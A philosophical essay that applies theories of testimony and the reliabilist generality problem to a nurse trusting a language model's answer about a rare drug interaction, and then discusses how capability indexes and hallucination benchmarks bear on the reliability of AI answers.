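*Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, a 1998 paper by Burge, extends his account to people who rely on computers for mathematical proofs. Somebody who believes in rational sources could easily accept that case, because people wrote traditional proof programs to follow rules of inference and chose those rules because they preserve truth. The output has rational sources behind it, even if the computer isn't one of them. But nobody wrote a rule for a language model to follow when it answers a question about a rare drug pair. Training adjusted the model until its answers were mostly good, and most of the questions were about something else.

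Anna-Sara Malmgren's *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) distinguishes two entitlements in Burge's account, one to rely on one's understanding of the words and another to rely on the rationality of their source. The nurse has the first, because the answer is in plain English and means what it appears to mean, but the second is in doubt. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on an internet forum, argues that when people exchange words they mainly care about the mind that produced them, and that as of 2025 no mind of the relevant kind was behind a language model's text. If that is right, Burge's first step fails for these models, since intelligible text would no longer be a sign of a rational source.

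Others think this makes too much of being human. Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, argues that the human-only definitions of testimony reflect intuitive bias rather than anything testimony requires. Cummins adds that if a model's outputs aren't testimony, neither Hume's followers nor Reid's can use their theories of testimony to justify believing them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, more cautiously models AI systems as testifiers by analogy, without insisting that they fit definitions written for people. Such an analogy may be enough to justify asking the same questions about which AI systems to trust as we ask about human speakers, but it's much less clear that it can support an entitlement to believe that depends on the speaker being rational.

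Even if a model reasoned well enough to count as a rational source, that wouldn't settle the matter, because Burge requires a process to be reliable in normal conditions, meaning roughly the conditions that shaped the ability in question. For understanding and believing speech, these include the evolution of language and the surroundings in which a child learned to talk. They don't include AI models, at least for anyone who is now an adult. Strangely, the nurse may still be entitled to believe the model. Graham explains that on Burge's view, listeners keep the entitlement outside normal conditions as long as they have no reason to think conditions aren't normal. Someone who mistook the model for a colleague on the hospital's chat system would be entitled to believe it about a rare pair, although it is right only 24% of the time. The nurse knows that it is a machine, and it's hard to say whether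 that alone is a reason to think conditions aren't normal.

Graham notes that within Goldman's process reliabilism, the Acceptance Principle is true only if accepting what people say leads mostly to true beliefs. When the speaker is an AI, an anti-reductionist who is also a process reliabilist therefore still has to say which type of process must be reliable. "Accepting what I'm told" is a very broad type that consists mostly of accepting human speech, so its success rate would hardly change even if every AI model were highly unreliable.

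### Lackey's middle way

Jennifer Lackey criticizes both sides. Against anti-reductionists, she imagines that some aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt the report, but you also have no reason to think that aliens mean by these words what we do, or that they aren't writing fiction. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the notebook. Her opponents report the opposite intuition, or point out that a traveller waking in a strange place trusts her eyes without first establishing that the window isn't a television screen.

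On Lackey's view, dualism, the listener needs some positive reasons, but these needn't be enough to justify the belief alone, since the speaker must also be reliable. DuVall lists six conditions: the listener believes the claim because of its content, the testimony is reliable, the listener is a competent recipient, the environment is suitable, there are no undefeated defeaters, and there are appropriate positive reasons. The environmental condition rules out luck. In Lackey's example, Marvin asks Alfred what city he is in, and Alfred correctly tells him Smithville. Marvin's belief isn't justified, because Alfred happens to be the only honest person in town and anyone else would have lied.

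This compromise is attractive to process reliabilists because it requires the source to be reliable and the listener to have modest evidence. But they still have to specify which type of process must be reliable and in which type of environment, since Smithville is a bad environment for asking strangers but a good one for asking Alfred.

### What recent writers conclude about language models

DuVall tests language models against all three views and concludes that they fail all three. On Fricker's view, listeners judge sincerity partly from tone, body language and personal stake, and a model offers none of these. It also has no evident reason to lie or not to lie, and since it always produces some answer, answering shows little. Magnus similarly worries in *On trusting chatbots* that the strategies people use to judge familiar sources don't suit chatbots.

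These are real difficulties for judging sincerity, but the nurse mostly needs to judge competence. Many models now decline some questions they can't answer, so the fact that a model answers can be some evidence that it is able to. More importantly, Fricker asked for the best explanation of why the speaker said what they said, and sometimes there is a good one. For example, the model may have looked up the pair of drugs in a database, which is a better explanation than most people could give for their beliefs about drugs.

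DuVall suggests that, on the anti-reductionist view, knowing how a language model works may always be a defeater, because choosing words by their probability isn't a process one would want to trust. I don't find this convincing. The model chooses words this way both for common pairs, where it is right 94% of the time, and for rare pairs, where it is right 24% of the time, so knowing how it chooses them can't by itself show us which answers to doubt. DuVall's example of two laboratories is a better argument. Their results are equally accurate, but one does careful science while the other consults a magic 8-ball, and most of us would trust only the first. A reliabilist can reply that we suspect the second has been lucky so far, since consulting an 8-ball is an unreliable type of process everywhere else. But if someone stipulates that this ball would go on being right, the reliabilist has to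 accept the uncomfortable conclusion that it is a source of justified belief.

DuVall argues that language models fail on Lackey's view because studies have found them unreliable on many subjects, which makes talking to one like asking for directions in Smithville. The thesis is explicitly about language models as a kind, so that its conclusions will still apply after the next release. That type is broader than any in the nurse's table, and it mixes old models with new ones and easy questions with hard ones. The Smithville comparison doesn't fit a nurse asking about a common pair, though it very nearly fits one asking about a rare pair with no lookup.

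The same choice of type may explain a result that puzzles DuVall. Language models can meet eight of eleven criteria for a credible expert within a domain, including a good track record, yet they fail as ordinary testifiers. It would be odd to trust a physicist about quantum mechanics but not about the weather outside. But the expert criteria apply to one domain at a time, while the case against models as ordinary testifiers covers every subject, so a model can meet most of the expert criteria and still fail as an ordinary testifier without contradiction.

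Sparrow and Flenady demand that people take responsibility for a machine's output. This would benefit patients by giving them someone to hold to account. But if a hospital accepts full responsibility for the model's answers on rare pairs, that doesn't make any more of them true.

### When a narrower fact defeats the belief

Now suppose the nurse does have evidence, and believes the answer because the model scores 90% overall. A colleague then mentions that the pair is rare. Does this defeat the justification for the belief?

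The rarity of a pair may not, on its own, undercut the nurse's belief, since many facts about a question, such as its being asked on a Tuesday, make no difference to how often the model is right. Rarity matters only if the nurse has some reason to think that the model does worse on rare pairs. A general suspicion that it does is enough to remove the support the 90% score gave the belief, though it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. If the nurse learns that the model is right only 24% of the time on rare pairs, she also has a reason to disbelieve the answer, because it is more likely to be wrong than right.

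The log can reverse this. If the nurse then learns that the model looked the pair up, and that it is right 90% of the time when it does, this evidence defeats the defeater. With the threshold for justified belief set at 85%, the nurse's position changes as follows.

| What the nurse learns, in order | Success rate it points to | Enough for belief at 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's overall score | 90% | Yes |
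| Its score on drug interactions | 80% | No |
| That the pair is rare, and the score on rare pairs | 24% | No |
| That the model looked the pair up, and the score when it does | 90% | Yes |

The model's answer and the process that produced it stay the same throughout, but somebody who knows only the first line is in a better position to believe the answer than somebody who knows the first three. Goldman's Jones similarly lost his justification when he heard a false story about his accurate memories. The nurse's information about rare pairs, unlike the story Jones heard, is true but incomplete.

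Anti-reductionists and reductionists agree about most of this. On the anti-reductionist view, the nurse never needed the 90% score, but the 24% figure removes the right to believe just as it does on the reductionist view. Burge himself doubted, "with some hyperbole", that the default right to believe could ever be decisive for anyone over eleven. Once a professional knows much about a source, the two views will often agree on whether belief is justified.

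There has to be some limit on which types can supply defeaters, or nobody would be justified in believing anything. In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith sees a maple through her window. Someone could truthfully tell her that people are terrible at identifying trees behind solid obstructions, but she can ignore this because she knows that the obstruction is glass. Similarly, the nurse can ignore the figure for rare pairs once the log shows a lookup. It is less clear whether the nurse can ignore the 60% figure for this question across ten wordings, since no test combined different wordings with a lookup. A cautious nurse will treat it as an undefeated defeater and call the pharmacist.

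### What the listener should have in hand

A global reductionist would want the nurse to have reason to think that testimony is generally reliable, and could count AI answers as testimony. Most adults could meet this requirement, but it would not distinguish a common pair from a rare one. A local reductionist would want more than the model's overall score. The nurse would need the model's success rate on a stated kind of question, reason to think the question at hand is of that kind, and some way to trace the success rate back to things that somebody observed.

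On the anti-reductionist view, the nurse can believe the model's answer without first having evidence that the model is reliable, but the hospital needs such evidence. If the nurse's belief is justified until a defeater arrives, someone has to tell the nurse which subjects the model is weak on, rather than leave the list in an evaluator's files. Anyone who takes the view from Burge also needs an argument for treating the model as a rational source. On Lackey's view, the nurse needs only a modest reason to believe the answer, such as the model's good record on similar questions, but the model must also be reliable, and the subject must be one on which a nurse wouldn't easily have received a wrong answer.

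Under any of these views, it would help to have one line on the screen for a rare pair, showing whether the model looked the pair up and how often it succeeds when it does (90%) and when it doesn't (7.5%).

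## Testing the philosophers' rules for choosing a process type

Anyone who shows the success rate for rare pairs next to a lookup on the nurse's screen has already chosen a process type. The choice seems sensible, but Conee and Feldman would ask what principle it follows. Since 2004, several philosophers have proposed general rules for choosing a type. The nurse's answer is a good test of these rules because we already know the success rates of the process types it belongs to.

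Dutant and Olsson (2013) point out in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that a rule can pick out several types instead of one, as long as they are all reliable or all unreliable. The nurse's five types don't meet this condition if the threshold for justified belief is 85%, because two are above the threshold and three are below it.

Feldman had warned in 1985 that a rule can choose a type so narrow that it has only one instance, which was Goldman's worry. He also warned that a rule can choose a type so broad that it covers both careful and careless believers, who then all count as equally justified.

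### The evidence behind the belief

In 2006 Juan Comesaña proposed that the believer's evidence should determine the process type. On his rule, a person's belief that p is justified if and only if the person has some evidence E, bases the belief on E, and producing a belief that p based on E is a reliable type of process. Every theory needs some notion of basing to explain why someone who has excellent evidence that a friend is innocent, but believes it only out of loyalty, isn't justified. Comesaña uses Conee and Feldman's own account of basing, so they can hardly object that it is obscure.

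Suppose the model answered that the nurse's two drugs are safe to take together. Then p is the claim that they are safe together, and E is the fact that the model says so. If p stands for only this claim, every belief of the type is about these two drugs. Their safety together doesn't vary from one nurse to the next, so the beliefs are all true or all false, and the type is 100% or 0% reliable. If p stands for any claim at all, the type is believing whatever the model says, which is 90% reliable. If p stands for any claim about drug interactions, the type is 80% reliable. The rule doesn't determine how far to generalize p.

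The type also changes with what the nurse knows. Adding to E the fact that the pair is rare lowers the rate to 24%, and then adding the log entry raises it back to 90%. This counts in Comesaña's favour, because new information changed the nurse's justification in the same way when we considered defeaters. But E also includes the exact words on the screen and everything else the nurse noticed. Wallbridge's *Solving the Current Generality Problem* objects that such a specific body of evidence makes the type too narrow. Matheson's *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* concludes that the rule leaves the problem unsolved and also makes reliabilists give new wrong verdicts, while evidentialists face no parallel trouble.

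In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons instead objects that Comesaña ignores how the believer gets from E to p. Two doctors might base the same diagnosis on the same evidence from a scan, one using a sound method and the other a muddled one. Comesaña's rule treats them alike. Lyons therefore calls it a kind of indicator reliabilism, because justification depends on whether the evidence reliably indicates the truth, not on how good the thinking was.

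### How people describe the process

Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson looked for the relevant type in how people ordinarily talk. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, Olsson (2011) argued that much of the dispute is factual. Conee and Feldman seem to expect people to agree about who is justified but not about whose belief came from a reliable process, because people have no guidance on which type to consider. Psychologists could test this prediction.

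Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, outlined an experiment in which two groups would watch about twenty short films of people forming beliefs. In one film, Wilma looks at a tree in broad daylight. One group would judge whether each person's belief is justified, and the other whether the person acquired it in a reliable way. Using separate groups would prevent one judgement from influencing the other. If the groups' answers matched, reliabilism would be well supported as an account of the everyday idea of justification. It would face a serious problem if the groups contradicted each other, or if the people judging reliability disagreed with each other.

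Olsson expected them to agree because of research on what psychologists call basic-level words. When people see a spaniel, they usually say "dog", although "animal" and "spaniel" are just as accurate. Jönsson found that people describe belief formation in a similarly uniform way. They tended to choose the same verbs, such as "seeing", "hearing" and "speculating", and said little about the particular conditions. His *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes* adds that these verbs, unlike basic-level words, aren't neatly organized into a hierarchy.

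Jönsson's rule makes justification relative to whoever is judging. The degree of justification depends on how reliable the judge thinks a type of process is, where the type is the one the judge uses, or would be disposed to use, to classify the episode. Most people would probably say that the nurse "asked the AI", which corresponds to the broadest row of the table. But the measured 90% doesn't directly affect the result. A salesman who thinks AI models are nearly always right and a pharmacist who thinks they are usually wrong would reach opposite verdicts about the same nurse, and both verdicts would be correct under the rule.

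Olsson's version, which Lyons quotes, starts from a taxonomy of processes. We find the most specific category that the episode belongs to, check whether it is reliable, and then choose the broadest category that matches it in being reliable or unreliable. The result for the nurse depends on where the taxonomy stops. If the narrowest category is "rare pairs", it is unreliable at 24%, and the broadest unreliable category above it is "drug-interaction questions", at 80%. If the taxonomy goes on to "rare pairs with a lookup", the narrowest category is reliable, and the rule selects "any question put to the model", at 90%. Lyons objects that Olsson gives no reason for a taxonomy to stop before it reaches the single episode. If it goes that far, a belief is justified exactly when it is true.

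Lyons also thinks that Olsson and Jönsson are addressing what leads people to call a belief justified, not whether it is. That seems fair, and Olsson emphasizes that reliabilism analyzes a concept and was never meant as a method for deciding particular cases. Feldman himself didn't demand such a method. But a hospital does need one, and "asked the AI" fits both a nurse whose answer came from a database lookup and one whose answer didn't.

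### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons would leave it to cognitive psychology to sort processes into types. On his rule, two episodes belong to the same type if and only if they have the same complete algorithm and the same parameter values.

An algorithm here is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. Looking up the answer in a huge table, adding one number over and over, and using the digit-by-digit method children learn at school are different algorithms for multiplying two numbers, even though they give the same answer. Psychologists already argue about such differences. Many think that we recognize faces by a different process from other objects, while nobody thinks that recognizing a ukulele takes a different process from recognizing a candle. Lyons uses the underlying mechanism to limit how finely we can divide algorithms. If no injury could destroy your ability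 to recognize dogs without also destroying your ability to recognize cats, you use one algorithm for both.

Parameters are psychological variables that affect processing across a wide range of inputs, and they must appear in psychological laws. They include mood, how a person divides their attention, and the contrast of the image on the retina. The day of the week isn't a parameter, because it doesn't appear in any psychological law. Truth isn't one either, because whether a belief is true has no effect on the steps that produced it.

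Lyons gives the example of an uncle who comes to believe, from watching Fox News, that immigrants are planning to destroy America. The relevant process type combines hearing, understanding and accepting what someone says, with parameters such as how well the claim fits what the uncle already thinks. It is neither "testimony" nor "watching Fox News". The channel matters only indirectly, for example if liking it makes him more willing to believe what he hears.

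If the nurse's process is entirely in the nurse's head, it consists of reading, understanding and accepting, with parameters such as tiredness and trust in the machine. If the nurse doesn't know the pair is rare, its rarity doesn't affect this process, and neither does a lookup the nurse never sees. All the model's answers that the nurse would accept in this state therefore belong to one type, which is 90% reliable if they are the same mix as the test questions. The type could also include package leaflets and colleagues' emails that the nurse reads with equal trust, since the identity of the source isn't a parameter. The table has no row for this broader type.

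This rule is the most principled so far. Someone who dislikes what it implies about the nurse can't just choose another type, because the algorithms and laws are whatever psychologists find them to be. For the same reason, the rule is very hard to use. Lyons admits that applying it takes a lot of empirical information, much of which nobody has yet.

### Dividing until nothing makes a difference

James Beebe's 2004 rule directly uses success rates. Its first condition, inspired by the vision scientist David Marr, is that all episodes of the relevant type must solve the same sort of information-processing problem, by the same procedure, on the same cognitive architecture (the same set of basic mental capacities). Too many types still meet this condition. If "recognizing a tree by procedure M" meets it, so does "recognizing a tree by procedure M on a Wednesday".

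Beebe therefore adds a statistical test. A factor F is statistically relevant to a type T if

P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T).

A type is homogeneous if no statistically relevant factor divides it, and the relevant type is the broadest homogeneous one that includes the episode. When someone recognizes a tree in good light on a Wednesday, the type includes the good light because it affects how often people recognize trees correctly, but leaves out the day because it presumably has no effect.

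The rule counts the subject of the question, the rarity of the pair and the lookup as relevant, because each changed the rate in the nurse's table. These seem to be the distinctions an evaluator needs, but the rule also requires dividing the twenty rare pairs with a lookup, because they include eighteen right answers and two wrong ones.

Dutant and Olsson proved that the rule must keep narrowing the type until it separates true beliefs from false ones. Take any type T whose reliability is between 0% and 100%. Let T+ contain the episodes of T that produced true beliefs, and T− those that produced false ones. T+ is 100% reliable and T− is 0% reliable, so membership in either is statistically relevant and T isn't homogeneous. Beebe's condition about problems, procedures and architecture doesn't prevent this split, because every part of T shares those features. If the rule selects any type at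 all, that type is therefore 100% reliable when the belief is true and 0% reliable when it is false. A lucky guess would then be justified, which is the result the rule was supposed to avoid.

An example from Lyons shows how process types can be narrowed without mentioning truth. Suppose someone tries to multiply two positive whole numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer only for 2 × 2.

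| Numbers allowed | Right answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| 1 to 5 | 1 of 25 | 4% |
| 1 to 3 | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| 2 only | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Every restriction changes the success rate, so every restriction is relevant. When someone works out 2 × 2 by adding, Beebe's rule ends at the bottom row and counts the belief as justified. For any other problem, it ends at 0%. But adding is a hopeless way to multiply, and the person who gets 4 this way is just lucky.

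### Attempts to repair the statistical rule

Dutant and Olsson consider two ways the rule could ignore some of the factors, but neither works. The first is to count only factors that take the rate across the threshold for justified belief. Rare pairs with a lookup have a rate of 90%, but the two wrong answers among them form a group with a rate of 0%, so this group still counts. The second is to ignore differences up to some margin below 50 percentage points. Any rate is at least 50 points away from 0% or from 100%, so T+ or T− will always differ from it by more than the margin.

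A better repair comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability gave Beebe the idea. Salmon allowed only divisions that we can make without referring to the outcome, so he would exclude T+ and T−. Dutant and Olsson respond with a new version of Smith, the tree-spotter, who now calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. This bad method usually gives the right answer near maples. Neither "near a maple" nor "near DNA of the kind found in maples" refers to whether the belief is true. If we divide by either one, Smith's careless belief may count as reliably formed.

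They think the trouble is that Salmon wanted the probability of a single event, which should take into account every available fact that makes a difference. Justification is different, because lucky surroundings can make a badly formed belief very likely to be true. This seems right about justification, but hospital staff deciding whether to give the two drugs may well prefer Salmon's probability. They want to know how likely the answer is to be right, given everything they can find out before acting, which is a separate question from whether the nurse deserves credit for believing it.

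Restricting the divisions to natural kinds, the categories that appear in scientific laws, would also block the collapse. But chemists, neurologists and psychologists sort the same episode differently, and Dutant and Olsson see no good way to combine their categories. They also show that there may be no single broadest homogeneous type. Imagine four episodes, one with features B and C, one with only B, one with only C and one with neither. Only the last produced a false belief. Suppose we may sort them only by whether they have B and whether they have C, so that "episodes with B or C" doesn't count as a type. "Episodes with B" and "episodes with C" are both homogeneous, neither contains the other, and the only broader type is all four episodes, which includes the false belief. The episode with both features belongs to both types, so the rule selects two types for it. Both are 100% reliable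 in this example, so the verdict is the same for either type.

Kampa proposed a more ambitious repair in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (2018). A narrower type is admissible only if it involves a narrower problem, procedure or kind of system than the broader type it came from. Suppose a type has five episodes, three that produced true beliefs and two that produced false ones. If all five address the same problem in the same way, we can't put the three in a narrower type of their own, and the type stays 60% reliable.

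This seems to leave out the surroundings, because someone who sees a duck in fog may use the same procedure as someone who sees it in sunshine. Kampa replies that the inputs partly define the problem. Fog changes what reaches the eye, so the two observers are solving different problems and their processes belong to different types.

That reply may bring the collapse back. If fewer inputs make a narrower problem, then multiplying 2 by 2 is a narrower problem than multiplying, and the person who adds is perfectly reliable at it. The eighteen rare pairs that the model looked up and got right are also a set of inputs, so Kampa would need to explain why fog makes a new problem and these pairs don't. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, poses a similar dilemma in which Kampa's types are far too narrow on one interpretation, and the proposal fails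 to clarify what reliabilism implies on the other. Tolly's earlier dissertation, *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem*, argued that a successful rule must take into account what would have happened in other circumstances as well as the causal features of an episode.

### Counting only similar cases

In 2022 the philosopher Stefan Buijsman used examples involving AI to argue that we should keep the broad process type but count fewer of its cases. In his examples, a user sees little more than a system's output and simply believes it. He notes that such users are common and include officials who are supposed to oversee a system but approve whatever it produces.

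Most of the rules assign all episodes of a user believing a system's answer to one broad type, because the user's evidence is always that the system gave that answer, people would describe each episode in the same way, and neither the user nor the system does anything different from one case to the next. Beebe's rule divides the episodes, but only because it collapses. To judge whether the broad type is reliable, most reliabilists would count all its cases, and Buijsman argues that virtually any machine-learning system is unreliable by that count.

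He starts with systems that name the objects in a picture. Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, and these systems usually have no "nonsense" label for them. Tiny changes to a meaningful picture can also cause errors. After one such change, a system labelled a yellow bus an ostrich.

Vision systems also make mistakes on realistic pictures. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues showed a system pictures of vehicles, first in their usual positions and then turned to other angles. It identified the upright school bus and motor scooter with complete confidence, but classified the bus as a snowplow when it was tipped over. It also classified an overturned fire truck as a bobsled and a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. The system got 97% of the possible poses wrong. Changes over time can cause errors too. Systems that predicted what shoppers would buy worked well until the covid-19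 pandemic, when people suddenly wanted hand gel and face masks.

Buijsman still thinks it obvious that people can get justified beliefs from AI systems, which do better than humans at some well-defined tasks. If a system is unreliable across a broad process type as a whole, but some beliefs based on its answers are justified, then their justification must depend on reliability over a smaller range of cases.

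The argument's weak point is the phrase "all possible inputs". Human eyesight would also do badly if we counted every possible pattern of light on the retina. Reliabilists such as Alston count the situations that people typically meet, and people rarely ask a computer to identify static. Buijsman replies with an example that uses ordinary pictures, a system that guesses gender from photographs and may be very accurate for one group of people but poor for others. If we count everyone whose photograph it typically receives, we get a mediocre reliability rate even for its good answers about the first group. He thinks a user could be justified in believing those answers, so typical use isn't the right range either.

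For similar reasons, he rejects Graham's suggestion that a process must be reliable in normal circumstances. For an AI system, normal circumstances might be those like the ones in its training data, but the people who collected the data may have left out normal cases. Normal circumstances might instead be those its designers intended, but designers can expect too much or too little of their system. The developers of GPT-3, an early large language model, seem not to have expected it to be good at so many tasks.

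Buijsman's own proposal counts only cases in which the input resembles the actual one and the process produced, or should have produced, a similar belief. If a system reports a hammer in a photograph, we look at similar photographs in which it reported a hammer or there really was one. Reliability over these cases must also be non-accidental.

The restriction on content matters because a vision system can be good at recognizing hammers and teapots but bad at recognizing printers. Buijsman's range also includes cases where the system should have reported a hammer, so it counts the hammers the system missed. This gives an odd result for the nurse. Suppose a model calls ten pairs safe and is right about nine, but wrongly calls another ten safe pairs unsafe. Its "safe" answers are right 90% of the time, but over Buijsman's range it is right in 9 of 20 cases, or 45%. A nurse who has just read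 "safe" mainly wants to know the 90% figure. The misses matter more to patients who went without a drug they could have taken.

### Setting the range

To decide which inputs are similar, somebody has to define a measure of distance. Buijsman mentions one that adds up the differences between two inputs, feature by feature:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ and x′ₖ are the values of feature k in the two inputs, and MADₖ measures how widely that feature usually varies. Dividing by MADₖ prevents a feature with a large spread, such as income on a loan application, from outweighing one with a small spread, such as age. The formula doesn't specify which features to include.

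Choosing a measure of distance raises the generality problem again, because with drugs that choice can decide the verdict. Suppose both of the nurse's drugs have close chemical relatives that doctors often prescribe together. An evaluator who measures distance by chemistry will count mostly common pairs and get a rate near 94%. One who measures it by how often doctors prescribe the pair will count rare pairs and get 24%. Buijsman's wish to ignore how people use the system seems to favour chemistry, since rarity is a fact about prescribing habits and not about the drugs. That would be dangerous for the nurse, because rarity affects how much the model could learn about a pair in training. A good measure of distance therefore has to reflect how the model works.

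Buijsman gives no definite size for the range. It must be small enough to exclude the snowplow mistakes when the bus is upright, and large enough to show that adding is a bad way to multiply. He forbids setting the boundaries by checking which answers were right, and this rule handles the multiplication example. If we count every ordered pair of whole numbers from 1 to 3, adding gives the right answer in one of nine cases, or 11%. The rule also stops a salesman from drawing the range around a model's successes. But a salesman who knows roughly where the model does well can still choose a measure of distance that makes it look more reliable, without checking any results.

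The condition that reliability be "non-accidental" is meant to rule out another kind of luck. David Henderson and Terence Horgan describe a region full of fake barns, where all the yellow buildings happen to be real barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and because it was yellow, she now takes every yellow building for a barn. She is always right in this region, but only by chance. Henderson and Horgan conclude that a process must be reliable across a wide range of possible surroundings. Buijsman considers this too demanding and asks only that reliability not be a matter of luck. He suggests that an AI meets this condition through training on similar examples, though he leaves a full account for later.

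Training may not be enough. Imagine a model that answers "unsafe" whenever it is asked about combining a certain blood thinner with another drug, because nearly all such combinations in its training data were unsafe. If nearly all the real combinations are unsafe too, the model is highly reliable over that range, and its training explains why. Yet it makes no use of information about the second drug, much as Fortuna makes no use of a building's shape. An evaluator could expose this by testing the few safe combinations. Under Buijsman's proposal, a nurse who reads that a combination is unsafe could still be justified in believing it. Perhaps that is acceptable, as long as nobody concludes that the model understands the interactions.

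### What language models change

Buijsman's main examples are image classifiers, which label every picture using the same steps. Language models differ in ways that affect both his argument and the rules. They can reply that a question makes no sense or that they don't know the answer, so meaningless inputs count less against them than against a system that must name an object.

They also make distance harder to measure. Two questions that differ by a single word, such as "not", can have opposite answers, and two that share hardly any words can ask the same thing. Treating ten equivalent wordings of the nurse's question as one input hides that the model got only six of them right, but treating them as ten requires deciding how near they are to one another.

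If the process is entirely inside the nurse, none of this affects its type under Lyons's rule unless the nurse notices it. If the process extends into the model, the model's workings count too. Lyons allows that a psychological process might include other people's thinking, though he doesn't apply the idea to machines. If his rule were applied to them, anything that systematically affects how the model computes its answers would be a parameter. A general feature of a question's wording, such as its length or whether it is a leading question, could be a parameter if it has regular effects. So could the amount of training text about a subject, which resembles the number of stored examples that Lyons lists among the parameters of human recognition.

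Sampling is another candidate. Developers often let a language model choose its words partly at random, so identical questions can get different answers. Lyons's algorithms may include an element of chance, and he mentions that drunkenness can make a person's answers less consistent. The setting that controls the model's randomness would play a similar role. A very narrow type therefore needn't be trivial. "This exact question, put to this model at this setting" can have a reliability of, say, 70%, which an evaluator could estimate by asking it a hundred times. The type becomes trivial again only if we also fix the random choices the model made, and no law singles those out.

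Tools make the biggest difference. The model goes through different steps when it consults a database than when it answers unaided, so Buijsman's point that the system does the same thing in every case no longer holds. Under Lyons's rule, the lookup is part of the algorithm. If the amount of training text is also a parameter, the nurse's answer falls under a type very close to "rare pairs, log shows a database lookup", the row the hospital chose by common sense. Lyons's rule provides a principle for that choice, but it depends on extending the process into the machine, which Goldberg would refuse to do, and on laws of machine behaviour that nobody has fully worked out.

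Several rules in the table below give 90%, but some use the model's overall score and others use its score for rare pairs with a lookup. Only the second group would have given a different figure if the model had skipped the lookup.

| Rule | Level it selects for the nurse's answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Comesaña, counting any claim | The model as a whole | 90% |
| Comesaña, counting this claim only | The single claim | 100% or 0% |
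| Jönsson | The everyday description, probably "asking the AI" | Whatever the person judging estimates |
| Olsson, if the categories stop at rare pairs | The task | 80% |
| Olsson, if they go on to lookups | The model as a whole | 90% |
| Lyons, process inside the nurse | Everything the nurse would accept in the same state | 90% if the model is the only source |
| Lyons, process extended into the model | The kind of case and the tools used | 90% |
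| Beebe | A group of answers that are all right or all wrong | 100% or 0% |
| Kampa, if only the method can narrow a type | The tools used | No figure for lookups in general |
| Kampa, if any set of inputs can | A group of answers that are all right or all wrong | 100% or 0% |
| Buijsman | Similar claims about similar pairs | From 24% to about 94%, depending on the measure of distance |

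## Measuring the model as a whole

Several of the philosophers' rules lead back to the broadest row of the nurse's table, where the model answers 90% of all questions correctly. Developers advertise figures like this, buyers compare them, and many users see no others. Some whole-model figures are success rates, which a reliabilist can compare with the threshold for justified belief, but others only rank models against each other.

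### Capability indexes

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty using models that have taken more than one, and gives a model more credit for doing well on the hard ones. A plain average would favour models that happened to take the easy ones. In the November 11, 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record at the time.

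The 174 isn't a percentage. An index value is "an abstract number" on its own, as Epoch AI puts it, and a separate curve for each benchmark converts it into an expected score. The curves are logistic, which means they have the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's index value, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and s is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose C equals D should score 50%. The same model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another, even within a single subject. In the data for Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142 at its medium effort setting. It scored 78% on mock papers for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test. Before anyone can compare 142 with a threshold for justified belief, they have to choose a benchmark, and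 that means choosing a narrower process type.

Stanford AIMS Lab warns that if one model has an ability of 1.8 and another 0.9, the scores may not justify calling the first twice as able. A single scale also can't represent every pattern of strengths. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract reasoning puzzles and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. One number can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions, so the post uses four.

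Another well-known index comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. It is a weighted average of nine evaluations, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight. Changing the mix of evaluations can change the ranking. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Within days, the two models were level on a revised index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Buyers may not realize how much the scores depend on which evaluations are included and how they are weighted. A Google slide that Willison describes lists the index under "Quality", with 61 for Gemini 4 Neon and 54 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The 61 does not mean that Neon is right 61% of the time, though a hospital could naturally read it that way.

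### Right answers and given answers

AA-Omniscience, one of the nine evaluations, comes closer to measuring reliability. It is meant to test both how many facts a model can recall and whether it recognizes what it doesn't know (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The original test had 6,000 questions. The current version has 3,000 on 42 topics, and models answer them without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Another AI model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

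The test produces two main figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering only in part. "Guess rate" is a plainer name for it.

Neither figure is the share of the model's answers that are right. Someone who believes whatever a model says forms no belief when it declines to answer, so the reliability of that habit depends only on the answers the model gives. With accuracy *a* and guess rate *h*, and leaving partial answers aside, the share of given answers that are right is

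*a* / (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)).

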